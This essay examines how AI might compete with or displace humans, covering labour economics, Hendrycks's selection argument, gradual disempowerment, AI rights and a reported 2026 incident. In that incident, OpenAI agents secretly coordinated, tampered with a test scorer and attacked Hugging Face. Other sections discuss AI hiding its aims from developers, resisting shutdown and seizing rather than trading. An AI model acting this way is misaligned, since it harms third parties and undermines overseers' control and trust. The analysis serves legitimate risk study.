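Predictions that machines will compete with people are far older than the rivalry between AI developers. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to "hold the real supremacy over the world" and that man would become to them what the horse and the dog are to man (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*).

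People who make such predictions today may mean quite different things:

- AI takes over work that people now do for pay.
- AI systems become a group with aims of their own and contend with humans for resources or power.
- Firms and states that compete with one another hand so many decisions to AI that people end up with little influence, even if no AI system seeks power.

When a program takes over a clerk's work, the money that paid the clerk goes to the program's owner or to customers through lower prices, so competition for jobs is mostly a conflict between people over income. AI systems would be a rival group only if they had lasting aims that clash with human ones. People could lose influence even if AI systems had no such aims and every system did what its user asked. Millions of people could also lose their jobs to systems that follow instructions, and a system that disobeys could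 try to seize power while nearly everyone still had a job. Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for the others.

### What made the slower party lose

As farming spread, foragers lost most of the good land, although they were no worse at foraging than before. Nobody enforced their claim to the land. The change was slow enough that many foragers had time to take up farming themselves. At Hanson's growth rates, a farming population that began as 1% of the world's total would have taken about 6,000 years to equal the foragers.

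Colonial conquest was faster and relied on force. The Europeans had better weapons and brought new diseases to the Americas, but they also had local help. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with tens of thousands of allies from cities that wanted to be free of Aztec rule, and the East India Company's armies were largely Indian. Many of those who helped the Europeans were trying to defeat a neighbour. The nearest equivalent today would be companies or governments that use AI to defeat human rivals and later find that they depend on it.

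Workers competing with advanced AI are usually compared to horses. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reports that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Tractors and lorries had made a horse's work worth less than its feed. The number later recovered to nearly 10 million, mostly because richer people kept horses for pleasure. Unlike humans, who own almost all the world's wealth, including the machines, horses owned nothing, could not vote, and were bred as their owners chose. The comparison fits best for people who have only their labour to sell and no claim on anyone else's income, who make up a large part of the world's population.

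Slower growth alone did not cause any of these losses. In each case the losing side also had no claim that anyone would enforce.

### The arithmetic of unequal growth

Slow growth does matter for relative size, and a small party can overtake a large one surprisingly quickly. Suppose the fast party starts with a share s of all output and grows at a rate g, while the slow party grows at a rate h. They are equal after t years, where

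t = ln[(1 − s)/s] / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + h)]

If the fast party starts with 1% of the combined output and doubles it every year, while the other party's output grows by 3% a year, their outputs will be equal after t = ln 99 / ln 1.94, or about 6.9 years.

| Year | Fast party's output | Slow party's output | Fast party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 22% |
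| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 89% |

Hardly anyone would notice for the first three years. Starting with 0.01% instead of 1% would delay the overtaking by only seven years. The growth rate matters far more than the starting size. At 10% a year, a party that starts with 1% needs 70 years to overtake the other.

No economy has doubled every year for a decade. AI computing capacity has recently grown faster than that, but computing capacity is not the same as economic output, and more chips require more factories and power stations. The calculation also assumes that the fast party is separate from the slow one, but if people own the AI systems, the table describes some people overtaking others.

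The slow party's output still rises by 34% over the ten years. If it could also tax the fast party at 5%, it would collect another 51 units in the last year, raising its income by a further 38%. The slow party can therefore grow richer even as its share falls, as long as it keeps what it has and can enforce its claims.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

People could gain by trading even with AI that is better than they are at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 10 houses in a day, and a person can write one report or inspect two houses. In the time each takes to inspect a house, the AI system could write 10 reports and the person could write half of one. If they trade at four reports per inspection, the person inspects two houses and receives eight reports instead of writing one. The AI system's owner gives up eight reports, instead of 20, to get the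 two inspections. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why poor countries can trade profitably with rich ones.

The argument from comparative advantage depends on the AI system's time being scarce. If its owner can run another copy, a person's wage for the same work cannot rise above the cost of that copy. Comparative advantage still implies that some trade is worthwhile, but that trade may not pay the person enough to live on. For example, if a machine can do the person's daily work for $20 in hardware and electricity, nobody would pay the person more than $20 a day, even if they need $50 a day for food and rent.

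The cost of living could rise too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable in an otherwise rich economy. It also presents a simple scenario in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. If that is right, rising wages today would be weak evidence about wages later.

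Finally, comparative advantage compares trade with no trade. It does not show that a stronger party would rather buy something than take it.

### Hendrycks on natural selection among AI systems

Whether AI systems would try to take things depends on what they aim at. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will tend to make them selfish, whatever most developers intend. His argument runs roughly as follows:

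1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, resemble earlier members, and spread at different rates.
2. AI systems meet these conditions, and competition between companies and between militaries may make selection stronger than designers' safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

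The conditions in the first premise come from the biologist Richard Lewontin and do not mention genes. AI meets them easily because developers build new models from old ones and copy whatever sells. This selection might work against people's interests. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. An AI that has become essential to a company's daily operations is also harder to switch off than one it could easily replace, and so more likely to last.

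Small advantages compound over generations. Suppose 10% of AI systems have a trait that makes them hard to replace, and that these systems spread 1.2 times as fast as the rest in each generation. Their share rises to 41% after ten generations and 81% after twenty. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems could eventually go through several generations in minutes.

But his definition of selfishness is very broad. It requires no intention, and he says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, also applies the term to an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. By that standard, a spreadsheet that replaces a bookkeeper might be selfish. The conclusion could then be true even if no AI system had aims of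 its own, so it does not by itself establish that AI will become a rival group.

### Breeding and running wild

Boudry and Friederich find a similar problem with "natural selection". Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too, but breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Blind selection in the wild usually favours selfishness, but breeders can select for whatever they want. Boudry and Friederich's main test is who controls reproduction, and so far people do. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself that competed in the wild.

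In the numerical example, if developers find and discard a fifth of the systems with the unwanted trait in every generation, those systems spread only 0.96 times as fast as the others. Their share falls below 5% after twenty generations. The trait declines only if developers catch more than one in six of these systems in each generation.

Developers can select against selfish traits only if they recognise them, and an AI system that understood how developers chose between models might hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system which hides its aims to protect them is already selfish, so hiding cannot explain how selfishness arose. For natural selection to produce selfishness, it would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it does not show that AI is safe. Boudry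 and Friederich point out that people also breed fighting dogs, and that an AI weapon could be deadly even under full human control. They also accept that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power could pose a grave danger.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. But they are less confident that breeders stay in control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers kept control of their animals because they selected for traits that did not affect that control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may affect it. Breeding sheep for thick wool does not help them open gates, but breeding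 them for problem-solving might. If cognitive ability does weaken control, the share of unwanted systems that developers catch in the example above would fall below one in six as the systems improve.

Boudry has continued the dispute, and his answer in *What Does AI Want?* is "nothing much". He does not dismiss evolution as a danger, though. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and regards it as better established than the main alternative argument, that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to stay switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of that argument is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." If it is correct, AI systems could resist human control without having evolved to be selfish, and controlling their reproduction would not be enough.

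### Losing influence without a rival

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that does not require selfish AI. They make six claims, which reduce to this argument:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on human work and thought.
2. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI wherever AI does better.
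3. As these systems come to need people less, people lose the means to make them serve human interests.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to protect the others.
5. So people could permanently lose control of their future, and perhaps even the means to survive.

In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and much of their power as customers. Governments would have less reason to educate citizens whose taxes they no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to the public. Machines could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders to fire on a crowd.

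The state could tax AI and share out the money, but the fourth premise makes this obvious remedy less reassuring. People who depended on the state for their income would have less power over it, just when it needed them less.

People could stay rich while making fewer of the important decisions, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare it with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs.

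The second premise applies the inevitability argument to handing decisions to AI. It fails where a rule binds all the competitors, or where keeping a person in charge puts a competitor at little disadvantage. A country could require human judges in criminal trials without losing many exports. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption shared by gradual accounts, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stopped early, while automation was still raising wages, workers might end up better off.

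The third premise has the least evidence. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners in rich democracies have considerable political power, though most no longer work. These examples suggest that established laws and voting rights can protect people whom the economy does not need. But Norway still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among younger people who expect to grow old. No society has ever been able to do without human labour, so nobody knows whether laws would continue to protect people in a society that could.

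### Bostrom on what competition might remove

Bostrom raised a broader worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition might eliminate the things that make life worth living, whether the winners were AI systems or altered humans. He reasoned that leisure, art, friendship and perhaps consciousness use resources, so beings that devote everything to growth would eventually outnumber those that do not, if nothing limited the competition. The most competitive beings might not be conscious or enjoy their existence. The result could be a technologically advanced society with nobody to benefit from it, which he later called "a Disneyland without children".

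A group that spends more of its resources on enjoying itself, and so grows more slowly, will eventually be outnumbered, but this may take a long time. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one grows by 10% a year while the other spends more on enjoyment and grows by 9%. The slower group has 29% of the total after a century and about 1% after five centuries. Yet its own resources grow more than 5,000-fold in the first century. It suffers only when the two groups run out of unclaimed land, energy and materials, because from then on one can grow only at the other's expense. At these growth rates, that would happen well before the end of the five centuries.

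A more basic objection is that competition helped to produce much of what people value. Play, music and humour may have spread because they helped our ancestors to learn, attract mates and make friends. Bostrom accepts that evolution once favoured such things but sees no reason why it must continue to. A future mind might prove its abilities by letting others inspect it, which would take fewer resources than demonstrating them through song. Both this possibility and the hope that good things will always be efficient are speculative.

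Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that can limit competition everywhere. This conflicts with Hume's and Mokyr's reasons for preferring many states, since an authority able to stop a harmful competitor could also silence a thinker like Galileo. Secure property rights would be a milder remedy. They would let slow growers keep what they have even as their share shrinks, but somebody would still have to enforce them against far more powerful neighbours.

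### When a stronger party would rather trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose extending such rights to AI. They expect that AI systems able to carry out long-term plans will, by default, have goals that humans do not want, which would put humans and AI in strategic competition. *Beyond Control* summarises their starting point as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for example, that humans and AI systems each get 3 if neither side attacks and 1 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

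Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property and make contracts, as companies can. An AI system that could sell its work and keep the proceeds would have something to lose in a conflict. An earlier version of their paper, which Goldstein (2024) posted online, compares this to the way trade between countries tends to promote peace. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace in the example, peace is worth 5 and attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 4, so neither side gains by starting a fight. But if each side expects the other to attack, both will still attack, because attacking is then worth 1 and staying peaceful is worth nothing. Rights would therefore make cooperation possible but not guarantee it, as with the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

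Peace also depends on trade staying valuable. If AI systems improved until human work added only 0.5 to their payoff, attacking would again be their better option. People often make this point by saying that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we want and we could take it if they did, is broadly wrong. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people cannot reach. People cannot hire ants because there is no way to explain the job or agree on payment. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle to trade would be much smaller.

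Grace's argument shows that a large difference in intelligence does not rule out trade, but a stronger party also compares trading with taking. Suppose humans have something worth 100 to an AI system and will sell it for 30, leaving a gain of 70. If seizing it has a 90% chance of success and costs 30, the expected gain is only 60, so the AI system does better by buying. If the chance of success rises to 99% and the cost falls to 5, the expected gain from seizing it is 94, which is more than the gain from buying. The East India Company arrived in India as a trader and became a ruler when conquest became more profitable. Trade does not reliably prevent war between equals either, since the European powers that went to war in 1914 were among one another's best customers.

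Granting AI systems rights may also worsen the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. AI systems that kept their earnings could invest them, and if their wealth grew much faster than that of human owners, they would become the fast party in the table above. The proposal may therefore reduce the danger of violent conflict while increasing the wealth outside human control. It makes most sense if AI systems will have aims of their own that people cannot reliably change. If developers can build systems without such aims, the case for accepting that risk is much weaker.

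### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about what AI systems do when they can cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a test of their hacking skills, although the company had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

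Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents tried to pass anyway by deceiving or tampering with the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They cooperated in fairly sophisticated ways. One agent organised much of the work and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked ruining their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group.

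This is strong evidence that AI systems can coordinate on a large scale without permission, but weak evidence that they are becoming a rival to humanity, because they were pursuing a goal people had given them, a high score, by means people had not allowed. METR's account does not describe the agents trying to gain land, money or lasting power over humans. Their willingness to risk their own scores is also evidence against seeing them as simply selfish individuals, although in nature members of a group often help one another at outsiders' expense.

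The agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since OpenAI decided which ones to run and for how long. That did not protect Hugging Face, which had no conflict with them. The incident also gives some support to Hendrycks's warning that developers may end up rewarding AI that only appears to be useful. If cheating had earned higher scores and OpenAI had then trained new models on the results, it could have accidentally selected for cheating.

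The evidence has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand long transcripts to analyse. For this it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms of access extremely restrictive. The agents under investigation also did not all behave alike, as one judged the plan to be malicious and refused to take part.

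### Whether people can race AI at all

Hendrycks retells the American legend of John Henry, who beat a steam-powered drill in a contest to bore through a mountain and then died of the strain. The contest was a race because Henry could respond to the machine by working harder. Humans as a species can do little to respond to AI in this way. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, while a developer can copy a trained model as soon as it has the chips.

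Earlier rivalries also brought benefits mostly when the competitors were fairly evenly matched. In Hoffman's model, a ruler whose costs are 100 times his rival's will fight only if the prize is worth at least 10,201 times the fixed cost of taking part. Firms that fall far behind in a patent race tend to give up. If AI systems became much better than people at nearly everything, there would be little reason to expect competition with them to make people more inventive.

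People can do better by using AI, but they then compete with other people who use it. A lawyer with an AI assistant may win clients from one without, and both may later lose clients to a firm that employs no lawyers. These are contests over who benefits from AI and who gives up control of it, and people on every side can still change the rules. They can decide which abilities developers train, who owns the systems, how to share the income, and which decisions a person must make. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, so that people can at least see how much influence they are losing.

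Such choices face the same obstacle as an agreement to slow development, because each company or country may fear that its rivals will not make them. Reliance on AI may also become harder to reverse. A company can quickly replace the AI that writes its advertisements, but a country whose electricity, payments and food deliveries all ran on AI could hardly switch it off to test whether people could still do the work.
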